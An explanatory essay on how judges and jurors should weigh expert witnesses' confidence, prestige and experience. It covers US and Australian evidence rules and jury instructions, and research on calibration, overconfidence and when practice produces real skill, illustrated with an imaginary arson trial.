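# How much weight an expert's confidence, prestige and experience deserve

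## The fact-finder's problem and how confidence is measured

Expert evidence is opinion that a witness gives on a matter outside ordinary knowledge, such as the cause of a fire, the source of a fingerprint or the value of a business. The fact-finder (the judge, juror or other person who must decide what is true from the evidence) usually cannot repeat the expert's work. Fact-finders therefore rely on what they can observe: how sure the expert sounds, how eminent the expert is and how long the expert has practised. Each of these might be a good, weak or useless sign that an opinion is right.

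Suppose a house has burned down and its owner is on trial for arson. Two fire investigators testify. One has thirty years of practice, holds a university chair and has written a textbook, and he is certain that somebody set the fire. The other has six years in the field. She thinks an electrical fault is the more likely cause, but concedes when counsel presses her that she could be wrong. Both are properly qualified and examined the same debris. The juror who has to choose between them knows nothing about burn patterns. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked the general question of how a layperson should decide which of two or more rival experts is more credible. The professor could be certain because he has spent thirty years learning what arson looks like, or because in all that time he never found out which of his conclusions were wrong.

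### Admissibility and weight

Courts separate the admissibility of an expert's opinion from its weight. The judge decides admissibility, which is whether the fact-finder may hear the opinion at all. In a jury trial, the jurors then decide its weight, which is how much it should influence their findings.

In American federal courts, the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) lets a witness qualify as an expert by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". The party calling the witness must also show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder and has enough facts or data behind it, that the expert's methods are sound, and that the expert used them properly in reaching the opinion. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in a reference manual for judges, traces this screening role to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*,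 a 1993 Supreme Court decision in a suit over whether an anti-nausea drug caused birth defects.

None of this settles which of the two fire investigators is right. The party calling an expert has to show that the opinion is reliable, which is a lower standard than showing that it is correct, and two opposed opinions can both meet it. The National Academies describe a case much like the imaginary one, *Elosu v. Middlefork Ranch* (2022), in which an investigator concluded that a pilot light had ignited vapours from oil stain on a wooden deck. Both sides accepted his qualifications and his method. But the trial judge excluded the opinion as speculative and at odds with eyewitnesses. The appeal court reversed that decision because the judge had weighed the evidence instead of only screening it.

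The line between what judges screen and what jurors weigh has moved a little. Many federal judges used to treat a thin factual basis, or a sloppy application of a sound method, as a question of weight for the jury. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2023 called those rulings incorrect, and in the same note it said forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty. Some gaps are still for the jury to weigh. For example, an expert with a sufficient basis who has not read every existing study may testify, and the other side can challenge the omission. The committee also acknowledged, in its notes in the U.S. Code, that jurors may lack the knowledge to judge an expert's methods or to notice when a conclusion goes further than the methods can support. It gave this as a reason for judges to screen testimony, but the problem applies just as much when jurors weigh the testimony that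 judges admit.

Australia's uniform Evidence Acts generally ban opinion evidence, but section 79(1) admits the opinion of a person who has "specialised knowledge based on the person's training, study or experience", provided that the opinion rests wholly or substantially on that knowledge. *Expert evidence*, the Judicial Commission of NSW's guide for trial judges, cites the High Court for the point that someone without formal qualifications may acquire such knowledge by experience. Other sections let a judge exclude an opinion that lacks cogent reasoning, but once an opinion is admitted, its reliability is a matter of weight.

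### Credentials at the gate and in the jury room

Both rules define an expert by what the person knows and how they came to know it, without mentioning how often they have been right. Martire and Edmond (2017), in *Rethinking Expert Opinion Evidence*, make this their main complaint about the Australian law. They argue that courts there assume that training, study or experience produces specialised knowledge, and never require the witness to show measurably better performance than other people. Researchers who study expertise treat that performance as its defining feature. This matters because professions promote people for many reasons. Martire and Edmond give the example of a forensic psychologist who earns a high reputation through careful use of assessment tools, good rapport with clients and clear reports, but who may be no better than colleagues at predicting which offenders will turn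 violent. If the psychologist gives such a prediction in court, their reputation rests on skills other than the one they are using.

American law partly meets the objection. Experience alone can qualify a witness, sometimes easily. One appeal court found a man with an engineering education and nearly three decades at Ford "abundantly qualified" to identify a kidnapper's car from surveillance video. But a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how he or she applied it to the facts. When *Daubert* went back to the appeal court, the judges said they had only the experts' qualifications, conclusions and assurances of reliability, and held that this was not enough. The Supreme Court also lists the known or potential rate of error among the things for a trial judge to consider, but that rate is a property of the technique,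 and an expert can still badly misuse a technique that has a low error rate in general.

After the testimony, the judge tells the jurors how to weigh it. Federal judges in the western states have a pattern instruction for criminal trials, the Ninth Circuit's *3.14 Opinion Evidence, Expert Witness*, revised in March 2026. Under it, jurors may accept or reject the opinion and should decide its weight "considering the witness's knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", together with the reasons for the opinion and the other evidence. This list is almost word for word the one in Rule 702, so jurors may prefer one fire investigator over the other because of the same attributes that qualified both to testify.

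Other courts are more explicit about the comparison. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 332. Expert Witness Testimony* (2023), when experts disagree, jurors examine the reasons for each opinion and "may also compare the experts' qualifications". In Australia, a High Court majority has said that the choice between conflicting experts depends in part on "impressiveness and cogency of reasoning". A fact-finder applying that test can easily end up judging how impressive the expert is as well as how cogent the argument is.

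The people who draft these instructions worry that jurors will defer to experts. The Ninth Circuit's text avoids the word "expert" so that the judge does not seem to endorse the witness. In Wis JI-Civil's *[Expert] Opinion Testimony* (2025), Wisconsin's drafting committee also advises against the word and calls the danger "judicial vouching", though jurors there are still told to consider the witness's qualifications. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *OUJI-CR 9-42* tells jurors that they need not surrender their own judgement to a witness because of that person's education, training or experience. None of the instructions from the Ninth Circuit, California or Wisconsin suggests asking how often the witness has been right before.

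### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Deciding whether the professor's certainty deserves any weight requires a way to score it. Confidence is how sure an expert is, or sounds, that an opinion is right. Felt and expressed confidence can differ, since a witness may have doubts and not mention them in testimony, and the juror can observe only expressed confidence. Accuracy is how often the expert's opinions are right, or how close they come to the truth. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of opinions that prove right.

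Suppose an investigator, Adler, gives 100 opinions, each on whether a fire was deliberate, and says each time that he is 90 per cent sure. Later evidence settles every case, and 70 of the opinions turn out to be right. If Adler were well calibrated, about 90 would have been right. He is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and he made 30 errors where his stated confidence implied 10. A juror who knew this record could read Adler's "90 per cent" as 70 per cent.

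The juror would need a fairly long record, though. If Adler's true rate were 90 per cent and his cases were independent, he would almost never score as low as 70 out of 100, but he would score 7 or fewer out of 10 about 7 per cent of the time by chance. A juror can therefore learn little about an expert's calibration from a handful of past cases, and almost nothing from a single case.

Overconfidence, meaning confidence greater than accuracy warrants, comes in more than one form. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), found that researchers had used the word for three different things:

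- Overestimation is thinking that one has done better than one has. A student believes she got five quiz questions out of ten right, and she got three.
- Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others. A student thinks her score the best in the class when half the class beat her.
- Overprecision is too much certainty about what one believes, and it often shows up as ranges that are too narrow. Asked for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the length of the Nile, people give one that is too tight. Across such questions the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

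These do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their performance but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that people have imperfect information about how they did and even poorer information about everybody else, so both guesses stay too close to what they expected at the start, especially the guess about others. Suppose someone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it proves very hard and she scores 2, as does everyone else. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest, overestimating her score and underrating her rank. An expert who is modest about his standing in the profession may therefore still be far too sure that he has a difficult case right. Much of this research used trivia and general-knowledge questions, so it cannot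 settle how specialists behave in their own field.

Adler's record does not separate overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy point out that when a question has two possible answers, being too sure of one's answer is both. The two can be told apart when an expert estimates a quantity. If an investigator says the fire started between 2.00 and 2.10 in the morning, but the evidence supports only a two-hour window, his range is too narrow, whatever he thinks of his own record or his rivals.

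### Resolution

A fact-finder needs an expert's confidence to have resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is how much higher the expert's confidence is when she is right than when she is wrong. Suppose an expert called Brandt gives 100 opinions, says she is "70 per cent sure" of each, and gets 70 right. Her calibration is perfect, but she has no resolution, because her confidence is the same whether she is right or wrong. It therefore cannot help a fact-finder tell which of her opinions to believe.

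Two more imaginary investigators show how the properties can vary separately. Castro says "90 per cent" in 50 cases and is right in 45 of them. In the other 50 she says "50 per cent", no better than a coin toss, and is right in 25. Dunn is right in the same cases as Castro, but says "99 per cent" where Castro says 90 and "80 per cent" where Castro says 50.

| Expert | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
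|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 90% always | 70 | 90% | 90% |
| Brandt | 70% always | 70 | 70% | 70% |
| Castro | 90% or 50% | 70 | 76% | 57% |
| Dunn | 99% or 80% | 70 | 92% | 83% |

Dunn is about as overconfident as Adler, but anyone who had Dunn's record could read "99" as 90 and "80" as 50, and would then know everything that Castro's better-calibrated figures convey. Poor calibration can be corrected in this way if somebody has kept a record. A record would not help with Brandt, whose steady 70 per cent gives no hint about which thirty opinions are wrong.

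### Three questions about confidence

People who ask whether confidence is a guide to accuracy may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers need not agree.

One question is whether surer experts are more accurate than less sure ones, which the juror in the arson trial needs to know. Among the four investigators in the table, the surer ones are no more accurate. All four have the same accuracy, though their average confidence ranges from 70 to 90 per cent. Such differences in confidence may reflect temperament, habits of speech or practice in the witness box.

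Another question is whether a particular expert is more accurate when surer. Castro and Dunn are, but the question doesn't apply to Adler and Brandt, whose confidence never changes. Even when an expert is more accurate when surer, that expert's confidence can't be reliably compared with another's. If Dunn says "80 per cent" and Brandt says "70 per cent", Dunn is surer but less likely to be right, because Dunn is right half the time when saying "80 per cent" and Brandt is right seven times in ten when saying "70 per cent". Jurors normally hear one opinion from each expert, so they cannot tell whether a witness is unusually confident on this occasion or always sounds that way.

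A likelihood ratio measures how much, if anything, an expert's confidence adds to what the fact-finder already knows. It is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Castro says "90 per cent" in 45 of her 70 right opinions (64 per cent) and in 5 of her 30 wrong ones (17 per cent), so the ratio is about 3.9. Someone who knew only that she is right 70 times in 100 would start with odds of 7 to 3 that her opinion is correct. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. For Adler and Brandt the ratio is 1, so their confidence does not change the odds.

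But suppose that Castro says "90 per cent" whenever the scene is well preserved and "50 per cent" whenever it has burned to the ground. The jurors have seen the photographs, so they already know which kind of scene this is. Among well-preserved scenes she says "90 per cent" whether she is right or wrong, so the ratio falls to 1 and the jurors learn nothing new from her confidence. It would add something only if it drew on features of the debris that the jurors cannot read for themselves.

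Unlike confidence, an expert's status and experience stay the same from one opinion to the next, so a juror cannot use them to tell that expert's right opinions from the wrong ones. They can help only in choosing between experts. Even then they help less than they otherwise would, because the judge has already excluded witnesses with too little training or experience. The juror must decide whether, among the experts who remain, one with thirty years of practice is more likely to be right than one with six.

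## Theory: why a coherent story feels certain

Experts who are often wrong do not necessarily become less sure of themselves, which makes long practice a less reliable guide to accuracy. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, noticed this as a young man, and much of his later thinking about judgement goes back to that experience.

### The obstacle test

Kahneman (2011), in *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes helping to choose candidates for officer training during his national service in the Israeli army. In one test, eight men who did not know each other and wore no badges of rank had to use a long log to get over a wall about six feet high. They had to start again if the log touched the ground or the wall, or if a man touched the wall. Kahneman and a colleague watched who took charge, who sulked and who lost his temper. After several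 tests, they discussed each man and graded his ability to lead.

The two assessors found the grading easy. A soldier who had led his team over the wall looked like a leader, and it seemed obvious that he would lead just as well in training and in combat. They rarely felt any doubt and were willing to say of a candidate, "He will be a star."

Every few months the assessors compared their forecasts with the opinions of the commanders at the officer-training school. The forecasts were better than blind guesses, "but not by much". This depressed the assessors for a while, but when the next batch of candidates lifted the log, they again felt that they could see each man's true nature. Knowing their record had very little effect on their confidence. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, by analogy with visual illusions, in which two lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured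 them and found them to be the same length.

This is one man's recollection, decades after the event, and it includes no figures. The assessors also never found out how the men they turned away would have done at the school, so they may have been better at spotting hopeless candidates than the comparison could show.

In 1973 Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky reported on another group of Israeli assessors, the experienced members of the army's officer selection board, who observed candidates for several days. The assessors also predicted the final training school grades of more than 200 successful candidates. They were well aware that research had found a correlation of only about .2 to .4 between such predictions and the actual results, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Even so, they predicted the two highest grades exactly as often as the school awarded them.

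Someone whose forecasts correlate .3 with the results ought to be much more cautious. The statistical rule is to multiply a candidate's distance from the average by the correlation. Suppose a candidate impresses the board more than about 98 per cent of the others, which puts him two standard deviations above the average. The best forecast of his grade is then 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the average, ahead of about 73 per cent of cadets. If grades follow a bell curve, he has about a 7 per cent chance of finishing in the top 2 per cent of his class and roughly a one in four chance of finishing in the bottom half. The board's impression does carry information, since 7 per cent is about three times the chance of a cadet picked at random, but a forecast that such a candidate will be a star will be wrong more than nine times in ten.

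### Confidence as a feeling

Kahneman describes confidence as a feeling rather than a reasoned estimate of the chance of being right. He says it depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind, neither of which requires much evidence. A person with only a few facts may even find it easier to fit them into one story, because there are fewer to conflict.

He sums up part of the problem as "what you see is all there is". People make the best story they can from the information they have, and don't allow for what they lack. At the wall, the assessors had watched a man for an hour in an artificial situation. They knew almost nothing about what would later decide his success, and even what they saw in that hour depended partly on luck, since the man who happened to stand nearest the wall might end up as the leader.

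People also tend to replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. The assessors had to judge how a man would perform in training and combat, but they instead judged how well he had done on the obstacle field. An experiment that Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1973 shows the same thing under controlled conditions. Students in a statistics course read seven paragraphs, each describing how a trainee teacher had handled a single practice lesson. Some rated the lesson against those of other trainees, while others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings, though they should have stayed closer to the average because a great deal can happen to a teacher in five years.

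A fire investigator could make this mistake too. How likely it is that somebody set a fire depends partly on how often accidental fires leave similar debris, which may be hard to find out. Judging how well the debris fits the investigator's idea of arson is much easier. The investigator might feel sure because the fit is excellent, even though an electrical fault would have left much the same marks.

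A rival explanation may never come to mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Was I Thinking?* reports a 2004 lecture in which Kahneman compared intuition with perception. People see an ambiguous shape as a letter or a number depending on what surrounds it, and they are not aware of having rejected the other reading. He thought intuitive judgements suppress alternatives in the same way. An expert who tells the court that nothing else could explain the evidence may honestly believe it because no other explanation occurred to him.

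Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) proposed a related mechanism, in which people rely more on reasons for their chosen answer than on reasons against it. To test this, they asked people to write reasons for and against each of two possible answers before choosing one and stating their confidence. Confidence became markedly more realistic. In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Confidence became more realistic only for those who wrote just a reason against their answer. Extra thought alone didn't help, since people who wrote only a reason for their answer stayed as overconfident as before.

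### When redundant evidence convinces

If confidence comes from coherence, people should become more confident when pieces of evidence agree, even if the pieces agree only because they measure the same thing. Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1973 that people do, and that they can therefore be most confident when they have the least reason to be.

Suppose two aptitude tests each correlate .5 with students' later grades, and an assessor combines them in the best possible way. The combined correlation is the square root of 2*r*² / (1 + *c*), where *r* is each test's correlation with the grades and *c* is the tests' correlation with each other. If the tests are independent, *c* is 0 and the combined correlation is the square root of .5, or about .71. If they correlate .8 with each other, it is the square root of .5 / 1.8, or about .53, so the second test adds almost nothing to the .50 that one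 test gives on its own.

The tests that add least also agree most often. The last column of this table gives the share of students whom both tests place on the same side of the average, again assuming bell curves.

| Correlation between the two tests | Combined correlation with grades | Students on whom the tests agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .71 | 50% |
| .4 | .60 | 63% |
| .8 | .53 | 80% |
| 1 | .50 | 100% |

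An assessor who uses the independent tests will often see a student who is strong on one and weak on the other, and will feel torn. An assessor who uses the redundant tests will mostly see scores that agree and feel sure, but will predict grades less well.

Kahneman and Tversky tested whether people feel this way by asking about 130 people to predict students' grades from two pairs of tests. They told them that all four tests predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in one pair were highly correlated and those in the other were not. People were more confident when they predicted from the correlated pair, at every level of predicted grade. They were also more confident about extreme predictions, especially of outstanding success, than about middling ones, although extreme predictions tend to miss by more.

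Agreement between independent sources is still good evidence. Suppose the odds that a fire was deliberate are even, and each of two signs is three times as probable if it was deliberate as if it was accidental. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 9, and the probability that the fire was deliberate rises to 90 per cent. If the second sign just repeats the first, the ratio stays at 3 and the probability rises to only 75 per cent.

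An expert can easily miss the difference. Suppose the police tell a fire investigator that the owner of a burned house was in debt. The investigator then reads an ambiguous burn pattern as suspicious, and a colleague who has seen his draft report agrees. The file now contains a motive, a physical sign and a second opinion, all suggesting arson. But if the debt influenced his reading of the pattern, and his report influenced the colleague, the three items together may be little stronger as evidence than the debt alone.

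### The strength and the weight of evidence

Tversky later studied confidence with his former student Dale Griffin, and they published the work in 1992. In *Decision Under Conflict*, an earlier summary of the project, Tversky (1990) separates two properties of evidence. Its strength is how extreme it is, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Its weight is how far it can be trusted, such as the credibility of the letter's writer. Tversky and Griffin proposed that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight. People should therefore be overconfident when striking evidence rests on very little, and underconfident when a large body of evidence points only mildly in one direction.

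Suppose a coin lands on one side 60 per cent of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Each head then multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

- Four heads in 5 tosses is a surplus of 3. The odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77 per cent.
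- Thirty-three heads in 60 tosses is a surplus of 6. The odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1, which is a probability of 92 per cent.

The longer run, with 55 per cent heads, is better evidence here than the shorter run with 80 per cent, although the shorter one looks much more impressive. As Tversky and Griffin expected, people in their experiments overestimated the probability when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and nearly even.

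They found something similar when participants briefly met a stranger, then predicted the stranger's behavior and their own in a series of games in which each player could cooperate or not. Participants were clearly overconfident about the stranger and slightly underconfident about themselves. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, later tested the idea in laboratory markets and found that the strength and weight of the information affected traders' confidence, prices and who made money.

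The account helps to explain why a vivid sign at a fire scene can produce so much certainty. A dramatic burn pattern is strong evidence in Tversky and Griffin's sense, but its weight depends on less striking facts, such as how many test fires have produced the pattern and how many of those began by accident. The account also predicts underconfidence. The younger investigator in the arson trial, who admits that she could be wrong, might have based her view on many small indications. She could then be less sure than her evidence warrants, and a juror who discounted her opinion because she sounded hesitant would make the error worse.

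### How confidence survives experience

By 1978, research had shown that experts and non-experts alike often judge poorly, yet people have great confidence in their own judgement. Einhorn and Hogarth asked that year why experience doesn't correct this overconfidence. They proposed a model of how people learn from outcomes, which takes into account experience, how often people get good and bad news about their judgements, and how important that news is. One difficulty they stressed is that people are bad at looking for information that could prove them wrong.

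Often the information never arrives, because people use judgements to choose between actions, and the action determines which outcomes they see. Suppose that 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and 80 of them would do the work well. A manager picks 50 after interviews that are no better than a lottery. On average 40 of the 50 do well, so the manager sees an 80 per cent success rate and concludes that the interviews work. To find out otherwise, the manager would have to know that about 40 of the 50 rejected applicants would also have done well. If the firm trains its new staff, the success rate rises and the interviews look even better.

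This problem can be worse for expert witnesses. When an investigator testifies that a fire was deliberate and the jury convicts, the verdict seems to confirm his judgment, but the jury may have convicted because of his testimony. If he wrongly calls a deliberate fire an accident, the person who set it has good reason to keep quiet. In the example of Adler, later evidence settled all hundred cases and exposed his thirty errors. A real investigator could learn of only two or three of his errors in a whole career.

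Even clear failures may teach less than they should. In his 2004 lecture, Kahneman said that people whose forecasts fail often remain convinced that what they predicted "almost happened". People who check their own judgements also tend to notice what fits. Griffin's *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence* describes 35 studies by Marks and Kamman of "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see a distant place without going there. Participants described a place they could not see, and judges tried to match the descriptions to the real sites. Both groups were confident that the descriptions could be matched correctly, but the results were never statistically significant. Marks and Kamman saw the reason for this confidence when they went to the site with a participant, who noticed everything that matched his description and overlooked the rest.

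Missing feedback does not quite explain the obstacle test. Every few months, Kahneman and his colleague got feedback from people who knew the cadets, and it did not make them less sure. A lack of feedback can explain why experts don't know their own error rate, but not why someone who knows it still feels certain about the next case. Kahneman thinks people usually trust a vivid impression of a particular case when it conflicts with their general knowledge. He later found wealth advisers similarly untroubled after he had shown that their yearly rankings were due to luck. He accepts, though, that experts' confidence can be justified in regular environments where they find out quickly about their mistakes.

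### Arguing an assigned side

Everything so far would apply to an expert with no interest in the outcome. But in an American trial each party usually finds and pays its own experts, and people who have to argue for a position tend to come to believe it. In earlier laboratory studies, people who argued a randomly chosen side in a mock court case or negotiation interpreted the evidence in their own side's favor and became less willing to compromise.

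Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested whether this happens outside the laboratory, among people used to arguing. They went to four international debating competitions, two in person and two online, where the organisers randomly assign speakers to propose or oppose a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. Because the assignment is random, any consistent difference in opinion between the two sides must come from having to argue the case. In all, 473 debaters from 58 countries answered surveys on 19 motions, both after preparing but before anyone spoke, and again after the debate.

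The surveys measured belief in more than one way. Debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, where the statement would help one side if it were. For a motion regretting the EU's freedom of movement, for example, the statement was that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. This question excluded their own debate so that it measured confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash prize.

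Debaters shifted towards their assigned side on both measures before the debate began. The gap between the two sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random debater from the proposing side would be more favourable to the motion than a random opponent about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This is a modest shift, about a fifth of the average in the laboratory studies. A third measure, in which debaters divided money between charities, showed only weak signs of a shift.

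The effect was hard to get rid of. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did not bring the two sides noticeably closer, and raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no statistically significant difference. More experienced and more successful debaters shifted their factual beliefs less, but Schwardmann and colleagues found no such benefit in their confidence that their side had the better case. The effect seems to arise partly because debaters spend their time looking for arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for having done so. This is much like "what you see is all there is", except that the debater's task determines what they see.

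Expert witnesses could be more or less swayed by the side they work for than debaters are. An expert may owe a duty to the court, may have a reputation to protect and knows the subject far better than a student with 15 minutes to prepare. But an expert may also work on one side's case for months, talk mostly to that side's lawyers and receive a fee from them. Parties also look for experts who already agree with them. When each side's expert supports that side, a fact-finder therefore cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of experts and how much from the work they did afterwards.

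The debating results make sincerity less reassuring. Lawyers who cross-examine a hired expert often suggest that the expert is saying what the client paid for. But if the expert has come to believe the opinion, jurors will see that the witness is sincere and may trust the opinion for that reason. Conviction may also make a witness more persuasive, since adjudicators gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side.

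### How much of the overconfidence is real?

Some psychologists think that the standard experiments exaggerate overconfidence. In a typical one, described in the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and how sure they were. Only 53 per cent of the answers were right. Across a series of such experiments, people who were right about half the time were 65 to 70 per cent confident.

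Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, objected to the way researchers chose the questions. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on a cue that has worked in the past. Asked which of two German cities is larger, someone may pick the one with a football team in the top national league. When only one of two West German cities with more than 100,000 people had such a team, that city was larger 91 per cent of the time. A person who used this cue and said "90 per cent sure" would be well calibrated across all such pairs. But quiz writers like questions that catch people out, so they pick too many pairs in which the cue points to the wrong city.

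To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One was an ordinary general-knowledge quiz from an earlier study. The other used every possible pairing of 25 randomly drawn cities. On the quiz, the students' average confidence was 66.7 per cent but they got only 52.9 per cent right, the usual overconfidence. On the city pairs, they were 70.8 per cent confident and got 71.7 per cent right, so the overconfidence disappeared. When the researchers selected only the city pairs that were as hard as the quiz questions, overconfidence returned, so the subject matter did not explain its absence from the full set. A second experiment with 97 new students gave similar results, with overconfidence of about 2 to 4 percentage points on the city pairs and 14 to 16 on the quiz.

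The students also estimated how many of each block of 50 questions they had got right. On the quiz, their estimates were off by only about one question on average, although their confidence in single answers was 14 points too high. Similarly, when Kahneman was in the army, he knew that his forecasts were poor in general but felt sure about each man. Asking about the overall record doesn't always get a better answer than asking about the single case. On the random city pairs, the students underestimated their score by about 9 in every 50.

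In the 1990s Peter Juslin made an argument similar to Gigerenzer's about selected questions, and Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised another criticism by showing that random error in people's confidence reports can look like bias. Imagine an investigator, Ellis, who is right 75 per cent of the time in every kind of case. His stated confidence also averages 75 per cent, but it varies between 60, 75 and 90 per cent for reasons unrelated to the case, such as his mood. A researcher who looks only at the opinions Ellis gave with 90 per cent confidence will find that 75 per cent of them are right, and may call him overconfident. If the researcher looks only at the opinions he gave with 60 per cent confidence, he will seem underconfident. Yet over all his opinions, his average confidence equals his accuracy.

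These criticisms make it unsafe to treat overconfidence as a fixed human trait whose size a quiz can measure. They do less to weaken the findings about what raises confidence. Kahneman and Tversky compared how sure people felt with correlated and uncorrelated tests, and the debating study compared two randomly assigned sides. Tricky questions or noisy answers would have affected both halves of each comparison equally. The dispute also doesn't show that professionals are immune to overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, list studies that found it among physicians, lawyers, engineers and security analysts, with weather forecasters as a notable exception.

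Gigerenzer's students also show that confidence can be informative and still be too high. When they said they were 100 per cent sure, they were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the random city pairs and 72.4 per cent on the quiz. Both figures are well above their average scores. Half of the students had read a warning that most people overestimate their knowledge, but it did not change their confidence. Offering a prize for the best performance did not reduce overconfidence either.

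A juror who hears Ellis say "90 per cent" should read it as 75, whether the cause is bias or noise. The problem is likely to be worse in court than in an expert's everyday work. Parties often settle the clear cases, so the usual signs may mislead in a larger share of the cases that reach trial, as they did in the quiz compared with the random city pairs. An investigator could be well calibrated over all the fires he attends and still be overconfident about the ones he testifies on. A party can also consult several experts and call the one who sounds surest. If their confidence varies partly by chance, as Ellis's does, the one it calls will tend to be overconfident even if the experts as a group are not.

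## Track records: where practice produces skill

Kahneman formed his view of expert judgement partly by watching himself fail at the obstacle test. The psychologist Gary Klein formed his by studying the commanders of firefighting crews, who impressed him. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, though Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying it out, looked for problems, and went ahead if they found none. More than a decade of experience had taught them to anticipate how flames would spread and to notice when a house was about to collapse.

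Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, and they spent several years working on the question together. They report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on most of the answer. Their sharpest remaining differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts get their comeuppance, while Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed.

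### Two conditions for skill

Both accept the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, and that supplies the answer. For example, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but researchers questioned them about particular cases and worked out which signs they were using. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

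If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein think burning buildings and sick babies meet the first condition, but the future price of a single company's shares does not. If public information could predict the price, buyers would already have acted on it and moved the price.

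A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but they learn which bets pay off in the long run. Skill also depends on how quickly and clearly professionals discover their mistakes. For this reason, Kahneman says, anaesthesiologists have a better chance of developing sound intuitions than radiologists do.

Long experience does not guarantee the right sort of practice. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that people stop improving when their work no longer challenges them, so a doctor could spend 10,000 hours on simple cases without mastering diagnosis. They also warn against reading too much into the popular figure of 10,000 hours. Researchers arrived at it by counting the hours that established experts had practised, which doesn't show how many other people practised as long without becoming experts.

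Robin Hogarth distinguished between kind learning environments, where accurate feedback teaches people the right lessons, and wicked ones, where feedback misleads them. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He would examine the patient's tongue with his fingers, and the patient would then fall ill. The physician was spreading the disease himself because he hadn't washed his hands. He had plenty of practice and clear feedback, but each new case made him more confident in an ability he didn't have.

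The two fire investigators in the arson trial work in an environment less favourable to learning than that of Klein's commanders. A commander who expects a roof to fall sees within minutes whether it does, while an investigator who attributes a fire to arson may never find out whether he was right. If the professor spent some of his thirty years fighting fires, he may have become very good at predicting what a fire will do next, but he would have had much less practice at working out how one began.

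Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. Auditors may be skilled with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and a financial analyst may judge a company's prospects well without being able to tell whether its shares are cheap. Professionals and observers both find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

### Why confidence cannot show whether the conditions hold

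Kahneman and Klein argue that experts also feel sure about matters in which they lack real skill, because people usually have no way of knowing where an intuition came from. An answer that comes from years of relevant practice can feel exactly the same as one that comes from a crude shortcut.

They illustrate this with a puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at leading American universities got it wrong, as did about 90 per cent at some less selective ones. Checking takes a few seconds, but nothing about the wrong answer prompts people to check.

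Experts can be good at noticing when a case is unusual. An experienced physician may realise that a patient's symptoms match no familiar disease and start a more careful search. But Kahneman and Klein doubt that experts are equally good at examining their own thinking and working out what their judgements are based on. Weak evidence that all points the same way can leave experts feeling certain, as the coherence account would predict. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how sure an expert feels, and to ask how predictable the environment is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

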